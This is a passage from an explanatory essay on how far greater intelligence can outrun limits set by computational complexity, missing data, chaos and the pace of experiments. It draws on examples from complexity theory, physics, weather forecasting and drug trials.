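Most problems engineers care about can be solved in principle, but how hard they are in practice depends on how fast the work grows with the problem's size, n. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one AI chip performs about 3 × 10²² operations a year. The table shows the largest problem the chip could finish in a year at one operation per step, and the largest a machine a million times faster could finish in the same time.

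| Steps needed | Largest n, one chip | Largest n, a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| n³ | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| 2ⁿ | 74 | 94 |
| n! (1 × 2 × … × n) | 23 | 27 |

Testing every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps. Each added choice doubles the work, so a machine a million (about 2²⁰) times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Even Lloyd's imaginary one-kilogram computer, running as fast as physics allows, could test every combination of only 193 choices in a year.

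A better algorithm can sometimes avoid the search, as multiplication avoids counting, but mathematicians have proved that this is impossible for a few problems. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, grows exponentially with the size of the board. Other proven limits are less severe. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs must distinguish n! possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so it needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a billion items, that is about 28 per item. Ordinary sorting programs already come close to this, so a more intelligent machine could reduce the number of comparisons only slightly.

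Quantum computers help less than people often think. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in the 1990s that even a quantum computer needs a number of steps proportional to √N to search N candidates with no clue where to look. For N = 2ⁿ that is 2^(n/2), so a quantum computer can handle an n twice as large as an ordinary computer can in the same number of steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with n.

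### P versus NP and the assumptions that fell

For most problems that seem to require an exponential search, nobody has proved that they do. The central open question is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Filling in a timetable under many constraints is in NP because a finished timetable is easy to check. Deciding whether a theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million lines is also in NP. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could find any reasonably short proof about as easily as it now checks one.

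Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in November that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, while Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to see one in his lifetime. The mathematical successes of 2026 don't settle the question, because solving many hard cases doesn't provide a fast method for all of them.

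Without proofs, researchers have relied on stronger assumptions, and in October 2026 AI refuted several of them. The best known concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of the variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. Researchers used it in hundreds of papers to show that other problems must be slow to solve.

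OpenAI's model found a refutation on 16 October and Lean confirmed it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. An Anthropic model found a different one on the same date, without human input to the core algorithm, Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reported. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, both algorithms count every satisfying assignment in

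2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. But it falls extremely slowly. For a billion variables, ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms, log n is about 30 and the exponent is still 0.9n.

The constants in the running time make the algorithm much less practical. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated that, for general 3-SAT, the proven bound for even an improved version beats the best older methods only on formulas with more than about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also proved, in a model that keeps only the main term of the running time, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can beat the older methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down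 a formula that large.

The theoretical consequences were limited too. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent in the running time from L, the length of the formula, to a fixed lower power such as L^0.99, and the new algorithms don't do that. Brunner and colleagues proved that many of the old lower bounds stay almost the same under this hypothesis. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network once. The assumption it would replace implied that no algorithm's exponent could grow more slowly than √n, where n is the number of points. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that the exponent can't grow as slowly as n^0.49.

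The new methods don't speed up every related problem either. They extend to choosing the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies an obstacle for problems whose solution must be connected. The natural way to describe connectedness takes about n log n variables instead of n, and the extra factor more than cancels the gain. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) finds a similar difficulty with choosing one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all the chosen points are linked to one another.

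Two other assumptions concerned problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and researchers had assumed that no method could take far fewer than n² steps. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, using a proof from an internal Anthropic model. They also lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

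The new method for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008. For n = 10⁹ this factor is 1.017, so the new method takes about 1.6% fewer steps if both methods have the same constant factors. Under the same assumption, n would have to be 2¹²⁵⁰ to halve the number of steps. The constant factors probably differ, and a more complicated method could easily lose more than 1.6% to overhead.

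AI has also strengthened the case that some problems are hard. OpenAI's October collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm for splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them can guarantee more than about 87.8% of the maximum. A standard method from the 1990s already guarantees that much.

These refutations are a reason not to treat a widely believed assumption as a limit. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). He thinks much more efficient computing may be possible in many areas. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost everyone, and Majdoddin's figures support this for the current algorithms.

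### Why worst-case bounds can mislead

All these limits describe the worst case. An exponential lower bound means that some inputs of each size take a very long time, but these may be inputs that nobody ever needs to solve. Engineers who check chip designs routinely use 3-SAT solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. The solvers use heuristics, rules that usually work quickly but aren't guaranteed to, such as using each dead end to rule out other combinations.

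In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one could colour the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy a² + b² = c². Such a colouring exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824, but not for 1 to 7,825. Testing every colouring of the larger set one at a time would take 2⁷⁸²⁵ steps, but their solver ruled them all out in about two days on 800 processor cores.

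People can also accept an imperfect solution. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route, and one that is 1% longer may be much easier to find.

Heuristics work because most practical problems have structure, and they can fail when that structure is missing. Cipher designers try to leave no pattern that would shorten the search for a key. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys of a 128-bit cipher would take one AI chip about 10¹⁶ years. Intelligence can still help by finding a pattern that the designers overlooked. Tamindir reports that in July 2026 Claude Mythos developed an attack on a simplified version of AES, a standard cipher.

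Complexity theory therefore shows that the claim that enough compute could solve any problem is false. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can design a better battery or aircraft, because an engineer needs only one good design, and the problem may have plenty of structure that makes the search easier.

### From equations to physical problems

The Navier–Stokes proof is about as close as pure mathematics comes to physics, but it is still a proof about equations, not real fluids. OpenAI points out that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a solution with unbounded speed marks the point where the equations stop describing the fluid. Predicting what happens next requires modeling the individual particles. A computer can check that the solution satisfies the equations, but checking whether the equations describe a particular fluid requires measuring that fluid.

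If AI progress stalls in medicine or materials science, the 2026 results make it less likely that the cause is a general inability to reason at the level of leading experts. Before 2026, it was plausible that machines could only recombine known methods and would stall on problems that needed a new idea. Some of the proofs do combine known methods. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said OpenAI's result on the zeta function used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. But his first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it was completely different.

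Physical work also includes problems that computers can solve and check exactly. Genewein and colleagues mention that AlphaEvolve improved matrix multiplication methods and circuits in production chips. Progress of this kind could become cheap. They estimate conservatively that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a $3 million run would cost about $3 after ten years.

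How far the ability extends beyond mathematics and code is uncertain. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That struggle is partly due to a lack of skill, which more training may improve. Missing facts are a separate problem because, as DeBardeleben observes, a model can't reason its way to a measurement that nobody has made. Access to the laboratories and instruments that supply new measurements is scarce. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors also grow until they spoil the forecast. Genewein and colleagues expect computation on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort to become cheap, but they caution that a superintelligent system would not be omnipotent and might be unable to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

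## What can be worked out without new observations

A mathematician can settle a question by thinking alone because the axioms already fix the answer. The answer to a question about the physical world also depends on facts that someone has to observe. Telescopes, hospitals and laboratories have recorded many such facts, and nobody has drawn every conclusion they support. A better reasoner could therefore discover a good deal without any new experiment, though how much depends on what the records contain.

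### What analysis can and can't add

Bayes' rule describes how a perfect reasoner would learn. For two rival hypotheses, A and B,

new odds = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B),

where P(data | A) is the probability of seeing the data if A is true. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. If sick people are 20 times as likely as healthy people to test positive, a positive result raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A second, independent positive result raises it to 80%. Reading the first result again adds nothing. If some result is equally likely whether or not the patient is sick, the odds stay where they were, however long the doctor thinks about it.

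Information theory has a general version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the state of the world, Y the recorded data and Z anything computed from the data alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Analysis can lose information about the world but can't add any. If an 8 and a B leave exactly the same smudge in a blurred photograph of a number plate, no software can tell them apart from the photograph. A program may still produce a sharp 8, but it is guessing from other number plates.

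The other number plates are data too, so the inequality has to be applied to everything a model has learned, not only the file it is given. The inequality also doesn't limit how much computing can help extract the information in the data. An encrypted letter may contain all the information needed to recover the message, yet be useless to anyone without the computing power to break the cipher.

### When two theories fit equally well

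In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), they trusted Newton so much that they blamed an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. The guess was sensible, because the same reasoning about Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846. Einstein's general relativity later explained the extra shift without a new planet.

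A good reasoner would have had some grounds for preferring Einstein's explanation. Astronomers could choose Vulcan's mass and orbit to fit the shift, whereas general relativity gave the right number with nothing to adjust. But a planet was still possible, and deciding between the two took more observations. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers measured how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun, which general relativity predicted would be twice as far as a Newtonian estimate did.

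Physicists who study quantum gravity have the same problem today. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, points out that string theory and loop quantum gravity are already sophisticated mathematical frameworks. No experiment has yet shown which of them is right, if either is. An AI could add a better candidate and rule out candidates that contradict themselves or known results, but physicists would still have to test the remaining ones with measurements that nobody has made.

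### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that intelligence can make up for scarce data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker in a binary code, one bit a second. They stop after seven weeks, having sent a picture of about four million bits, roughly the size of a small digital photograph. Scientists study it for ten years before a second picture arrives. By the third, the scientists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' world, which has five dimensions. The senders think far more slowly and never realise how much they have revealed.

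Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory. He accepts that each additional bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

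A basic webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits. Yudkowsky has reportedly estimated that the laws of physics could fit into about 500. But nearly all the bits in the frame describe the apple's skin, the lighting and the background. Three frames give only three heights for the apple's fall, which are just enough to calculate a starting position, a starting speed and an acceleration, but not to check that the acceleration is constant.

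An observer can't distinguish Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's using three video frames of a falling apple. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about two centimetres by the third. Relativity changes the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface by less than one part in a billion, so it would change the distance fallen by less than the width of an atom, while a pixel might cover a millimetre. The observer also doesn't know the Earth's mass, so even a visible difference could be explained by a slightly heavier planet.

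A computational physicist who writes as titotal set out many of the objections in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The apple might be falling because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against it, because they don't visibly attract each other. Two 100-gram apples at rest half a metre apart in empty space would each move about a billionth of a metre in the first ten seconds. (The essay gives a distance about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force of the attraction between the two.

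The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were a trick. They came from computer animations, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky in the comments. One argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, so a mind fluent in the mathematics would have no reason to rank it far below Newton's. Another pointed out that both sides face a difficulty, because the observer also needs rules connecting the laws to the pixels, which must specify that there is a camera, a planet and an apple. These rules are much longer than the laws, so a reasoner that prefers the shortest complete explanation might accept a worse law to get shorter rules.

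Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and titotal is over the word "hypothesis". A reasoner that lists every short theory has general relativity on its list before it sees a single frame of the falling apple. The frames give it no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, because both predict the same pixels. So Yudkowsky may be right that the reasoner would be considering general relativity. But nobody could safely use the theory to correct a satellite's clock on that evidence, and titotal is right to reject the stronger claim that the apple would reveal which theory is true.

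### What people overlook in existing data

An actual AI has much more data than three frames. *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023) concedes that a few frames may not be enough to derive general relativity, but argues that the whole internet is almost certainly enough to train an AI from below human level to far above it. That claim is about learning to reason, and it doesn't imply that the internet contains the answer to any particular question. Still, scientists have sometimes found answers in records that were already decades old.

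In 1619 Johannes Kepler published his finding that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. A planet moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². Replacing T² with r³ shows that the acceleration is proportional to 1/r², which is how Newton's gravity weakens with distance. The algebra takes two lines, but Newton did not publish the law until 1687. Astronomers had lacked a way of thinking about force and acceleration, which a better reasoner could have worked out without new observations.

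In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that one group of papers described what fish oil does to blood and another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Reading them was enough for Swanson to propose fish oil as a promising treatment, but testing it required patients. A small clinical trial later found some benefit. A machine that has read every paper should find many more such links.

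### Why 1,570 patients

Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by 0.1 standard deviations. If patients' blood pressures have a standard deviation of 15 units, the benefit is 1.5 units, which is easy to lose among the differences between people. Researchers compare the average of a treated group with the average of an untreated one. Each average has a random error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation and n the number of patients in the group, so halving the error takes four times as many patients. The number needed in each group is

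n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²,

where δ is the size of the effect. The usual choices are a 5% risk of a false alarm, for which z₁ is 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), for which z₂ is 0.84. With δ/σ at 0.1, n is about 1,570, or 3,140 patients in all.

A cleverer statistical test doesn't reduce this number. For measurements that follow a bell curve, statisticians have proved that no unbiased test is more likely to detect the effect than the standard one at the same risk of a false alarm. The analyst can reduce the number only by changing what goes into the formula.

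| Change to the trial | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| None (effect of 0.1 standard deviations) | 1,570 |
| Medical records predict half the variation between patients | 785 |
| Standard deviation halved by less noisy measurement | 393 |
| Drug twice as effective | 393 |
| Drug five times as effective | 63 |

Intelligence can help with all of these changes. Choosing a better drug to test reduces the number of patients the most, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An AI might also discover which patients benefit. If a drug has an effect of 0.5 standard deviations in one patient in five and no effect in the rest, the average effect is 0.1. A trial restricted to the patients who benefit would need about 63 per group instead of 1,570, if the AI could identify them from data collected earlier.

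If half the variance in a trial comes from the instrument and half from real differences between people, even a perfect instrument would only halve the number of patients needed. Data from earlier trials of similar drugs can also replace some of the patients, but those data came from observations too. None of this changes how long each patient takes to respond.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error of δ₀, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance, which happens after

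t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Because of the logarithm, measuring ten times more accurately adds a constant 2.3/λ to the forecast time. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days, so exponentially better instruments extend the forecast only linearly. Weather forecasting has roughly followed this pattern. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in 2015 that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, while computing power and satellite coverage grew enormously.

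In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, argued that weather forecasts have a limit, even though the formula allows forecasts of any length if the measurements are good enough. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger ones. In a standard picture of turbulence, an eddy half the size of another turns over in about 63% of the time. If observing eddies of one size extends the forecast by a day, observing those half as large adds 0.63 of a day, the next size down adds 0.40, and so on. The total stays below 2.8 days, even with perfect observations. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks.

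Machine-learning models now produce better forecasts with much less computation, but it is still unclear whether that limit is right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. The new model learned from decades of stored weather data, so its improvements are evidence that forecasters had not yet used all the information in those data.

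Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested the two-week limit in 2025. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts made with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until the results best matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

The adjustments used the weather that the model was supposed to predict, so this method can't produce real forecasts. The result still suggests that better starting data could extend forecasts well past two weeks. But some of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, four days ahead.

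A more serious reason for doubt comes from Tobias Selz and George Craig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, who found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models. The butterfly effect is largely missing from a model like Pangu-Weather, so long forecasts look easier than they are. Because that effect causes the limit on forecasting, such a model can't be used to show that the limit doesn't exist, though the two-week figure might be too low.

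Chaos prevents some forecasts but leaves many others possible. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next year. Engineers can also make a system less sensitive to small disturbances, or correct it as it drifts, as a pilot does in gusty air.

### Opponents who don't want to be predicted

Unlike the weather, people can react to a forecast, which adds to the difficulty of predicting them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move by rolling a die will on average win, lose and draw a third of the time each, whatever the other player does, so a superintelligence would do no better against that player than a child would. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player game with finitely many strategies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a best strategy,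 often a random one, that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent.

In games, most people don't play randomly, and a machine can exploit their habits until they notice. People can also hide information or plant false data, and more analysis of those data may only increase the machine's confidence in the wrong answer. In markets, the forecast changes the outcome. If traders learn that a share will be worth more tomorrow, they buy it now, and the price rises today instead.

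However, winning doesn't always require predicting what an opponent will do. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing the grandmaster's next move because it has a good reply to each possible move. Being unpredictable protects an opponent only as far as the rules and the opponent's resources allow.

### AIXI, a perfect learner that still has to look

Computer scientists have a precise definition of an ideal reasoner. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, devised it and named it AIXI. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when the resulting knowledge is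 expected to be useful.

No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all these environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A specialised program may do better in a particular environment. AIXI cannot be built, because no computer can carry out its full calculation. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the simplest of these programs need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain.

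The theory behind AIXI, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, shows how much an ideal learner has to observe. If a program of K bits generates the environment, the learner gives that program a starting weight of about 2^(−K). Over any length of time, the learner's total prediction loss, measured with base-2 logarithms, then exceeds that of someone who knew the program from the start by at most about K bits. The mathematical case for Yudkowsky's optimism is that if the world were nothing but 500 bits of physical law, having to learn the law would add at most about 500 bits to the total loss, which is very little.

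But the program must also include everything the laws don't determine, such as which species evolved on Earth and which mutations a patient's tumour carries. Many of these facts can't be compressed into a short description. Suppose two worlds are identical except for one fact that has not yet affected any observation. Even AIXI, the most intelligent agent that mathematicians have defined, will make the same predictions in both, so in at least one it will be wrong or unsure until it observes more.

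### Lerchner's abstraction barrier

Real AI systems may face a limit well below AIXI's. Alexander Lerchner, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, argues that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to go beyond human concepts. In his view, computation manipulates symbols, and only an agent with experiences can make the initial connection between new symbols and physical reality. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and treat it as a hypothesis. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, all of it from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

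That is probably true, but the model in this thought experiment might fail because it lacked observations rather than because it couldn't form concepts. Scholars before Newton had no measurements of the speed of light, electric currents or Mercury's shifting orbit. Kepler's work on planetary orbits is a better test because the data were already sufficient.

In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of data on the motions of the Sun, planets and large moons, then used a second program to search for a short formula that matched what the network had learned. The second program found Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also recovered the masses of the bodies. However, the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the method started with the concept of force.

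Other attempts have been less successful. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of a single law for all of them. So a model can find useful patterns in data without finding the rule that generated them.

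Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument about language models. He distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases. Einstein had too few anomalies to generalise from. Experiments had shown that all objects fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion, and Mercury's orbit was the only known failure of Newton's theory. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of the leap Einstein made, and proposes training AI on physically realistic simulated worlds.

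Einstein's leap was hard, but the history doesn't show that a language model can't make one. The mathematics of 2026 is evidence against a strict barrier, at least for abstract ideas. In May, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan described this as real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

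It is less clear whether machines can do the same for physical concepts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training through interaction with the world might overcome the barrier, and that large groups of AI systems could outperform people even if no single system did. New concepts would still need testing against reality, so in the worst case experiments would limit the speed of progress.

### Models that have never heard of Einstein

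In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 to test whether it would discover general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Einstein's success proves that the existing evidence was enough to arrive at the theory, so if the model failed, the failure would be one of reasoning. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that simply telling a modern model to forget the last century doesn't work, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

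Several groups have trained models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on writing from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of experiments, such as those showing the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, one of its answers suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. The model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the language of old physics books. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before special relativity.

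Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the largest such model in April 2026, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They tested whether it could learn to program from a few examples with no knowledge of digital computers. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few, always with a one-line program or a small change to an example. In its best solution, it saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger versions did slowly but steadily better.

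These results are weak evidence about the strongest AI systems, because the models are so small. Training a language model takes about six operations per connection per token, so training talkie, which has 13 billion connections, took roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much. Poor scans widen the gap, because a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained with the same compute on human transcriptions.

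Success would also be hard to interpret, because later text can leak into the training data. Talkie has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War because modern text slipped through the filters. A single leaked footnote about curved space could spoil the experiment. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their 54 billion tokens extensively and wrote a test of 2,344 historical events to check whether their model had knowledge from after its cutoff. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an expert committee choose the breakthrough without telling the developers and supply a dataset that stops just before it.

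A shortage of old writing may limit the test more than a shortage of chips. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody expected that system to discover general relativity, even though its training data included descriptions of the theory.

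## Why experiments set the pace of discovery

When existing records don't hold the answer, someone has to run an experiment, and little of the time that takes depends on how fast anyone thinks. In January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine 340 days later, even though governments had spent billions of dollars to get vaccines sooner. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days, though the design was that quick because of years of earlier research.

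### The steps of an experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers choose a question, prepare what they need, wait for a physical process to run, measure the outcome and interpret it. Faster reasoning shortens some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | In a drug trial | What faster reasoning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Pick a disease, a target in the body and a dose | Shorten it greatly |
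| Preparing | Make the drug, pass an ethics review, recruit patients | Shorten the planning and paperwork |
| Waiting | Treat patients for a year | Nothing, unless another measurement gives an earlier answer |
| Measuring | Test how well patients breathe | Very little |
| Interpreting | Compare treated and untreated patients | Shorten it greatly |

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy divides the causes of delay differently, into insight, routine work, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and verification. He expects AI to speed up insight and routine work the most, and experiments and verification only partly. The table leaves out infrastructure because most experiments use equipment that already exists. When an experiment needs a new telescope or factory, building it can take longer than everything else combined.

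How long researchers must wait for a result depends on what they measure. In autumn 2026 Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, gave a new painkiller to its first human volunteer within four months of choosing the compound. Insilico Medicine's *Establishing Local R&D Loop in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that staff tested his response to pain within hours of a dose, using cold, electric shocks and capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. Measuring a drug's effect on a chronic disease can take years. The trial provides almost no evidence that the painkiller works, because the only volunteer was the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who knew what he was taking.

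Researchers can also replace a slow test with a quicker one. The Wright brothers tried as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which took far less time than building and flying 200 gliders. Their rival Samuel Langley worked from models too, but his full-sized aircraft didn't behave like them and fell into the Potomac River in 1903. Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management tells both stories in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times. A quick test is useful only if its results match those of the slow test, and researchers have to run the slow test at least sometimes to find out.

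### Rounds that have to wait for each other

Most discoveries take more than one experiment. Suppose a team needs twelve rounds to develop a new battery material, each with four weeks of laboratory work and three weeks of deciding what to try next. The project takes 84 weeks. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut it to 48 weeks, and faster thinking could not shorten it further. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that six rounds were enough, the project would take 24 weeks.

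Halving the number of rounds would cut the project to 42 weeks, even if the thinking took as long as before. This would save more time than making the thinking instant and keeping all twelve rounds. Better reasoning therefore helps most by reducing the number of experiments needed.

The team can't run all twelve rounds at once, because each result determines what to try next. A chemist needs to know whether a coating cracks before deciding whether to make it thicker or change the ingredients. But the team can, to some extent, prepare for every possible result. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, the team can run the first experiment alongside both possible follow-ups and ignore the one it doesn't need. The table shows what this requires if thinking takes no time.

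| Rounds covered at once | Experiments in total | Weeks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 28 | 16 |
| 4 | 45 | 12 |
| 6 | 126 | 8 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 4 |

Halving the time takes only 50% more experiments, which many companies would gladly pay for. Finishing in four weeks takes 341 times as many. The number of experiments needed also rises steeply with the number of possible outcomes. With ten outcomes instead of two, covering two rounds at once means running 11 experiments and wasting nine of them. Running rounds at once also fails if the second experiment needs something the first produces, such as a new generation of mice, or if the first gives a result nobody anticipated.

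Separate projects are much easier to run in parallel than the steps of a single project. Hundreds of companies can test different drugs at the same time if there are enough patients and clinics. More reasoning could therefore lead to many more new drugs each year without making any one of them arrive much sooner.

### Where ten years of drug trials go

Companies test a new drug on people in three phases. In Phase I, researchers take several months to find a safe dose by giving the drug to 20 to 100 people. In Phase II, they take up to two years to test whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients. In Phase III, they take one to four years to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. These figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

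Even the longest of these times add up to less than seven years. Yet clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and collects data on them. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Development took longer in 2025 than in either previous year, even as AI tools were spreading.

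Part of the extra time passes between trials, while a company decides whether to continue and arranges the next one. These gaps typically totaled 17 months in 2024, according to Drug Store News, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* found that they grew by three months in 2025. That makes about 20 months, or a sixth of the ten years. Enrolling patients also took longer, at 16.3 months compared with 14.9 the year before.

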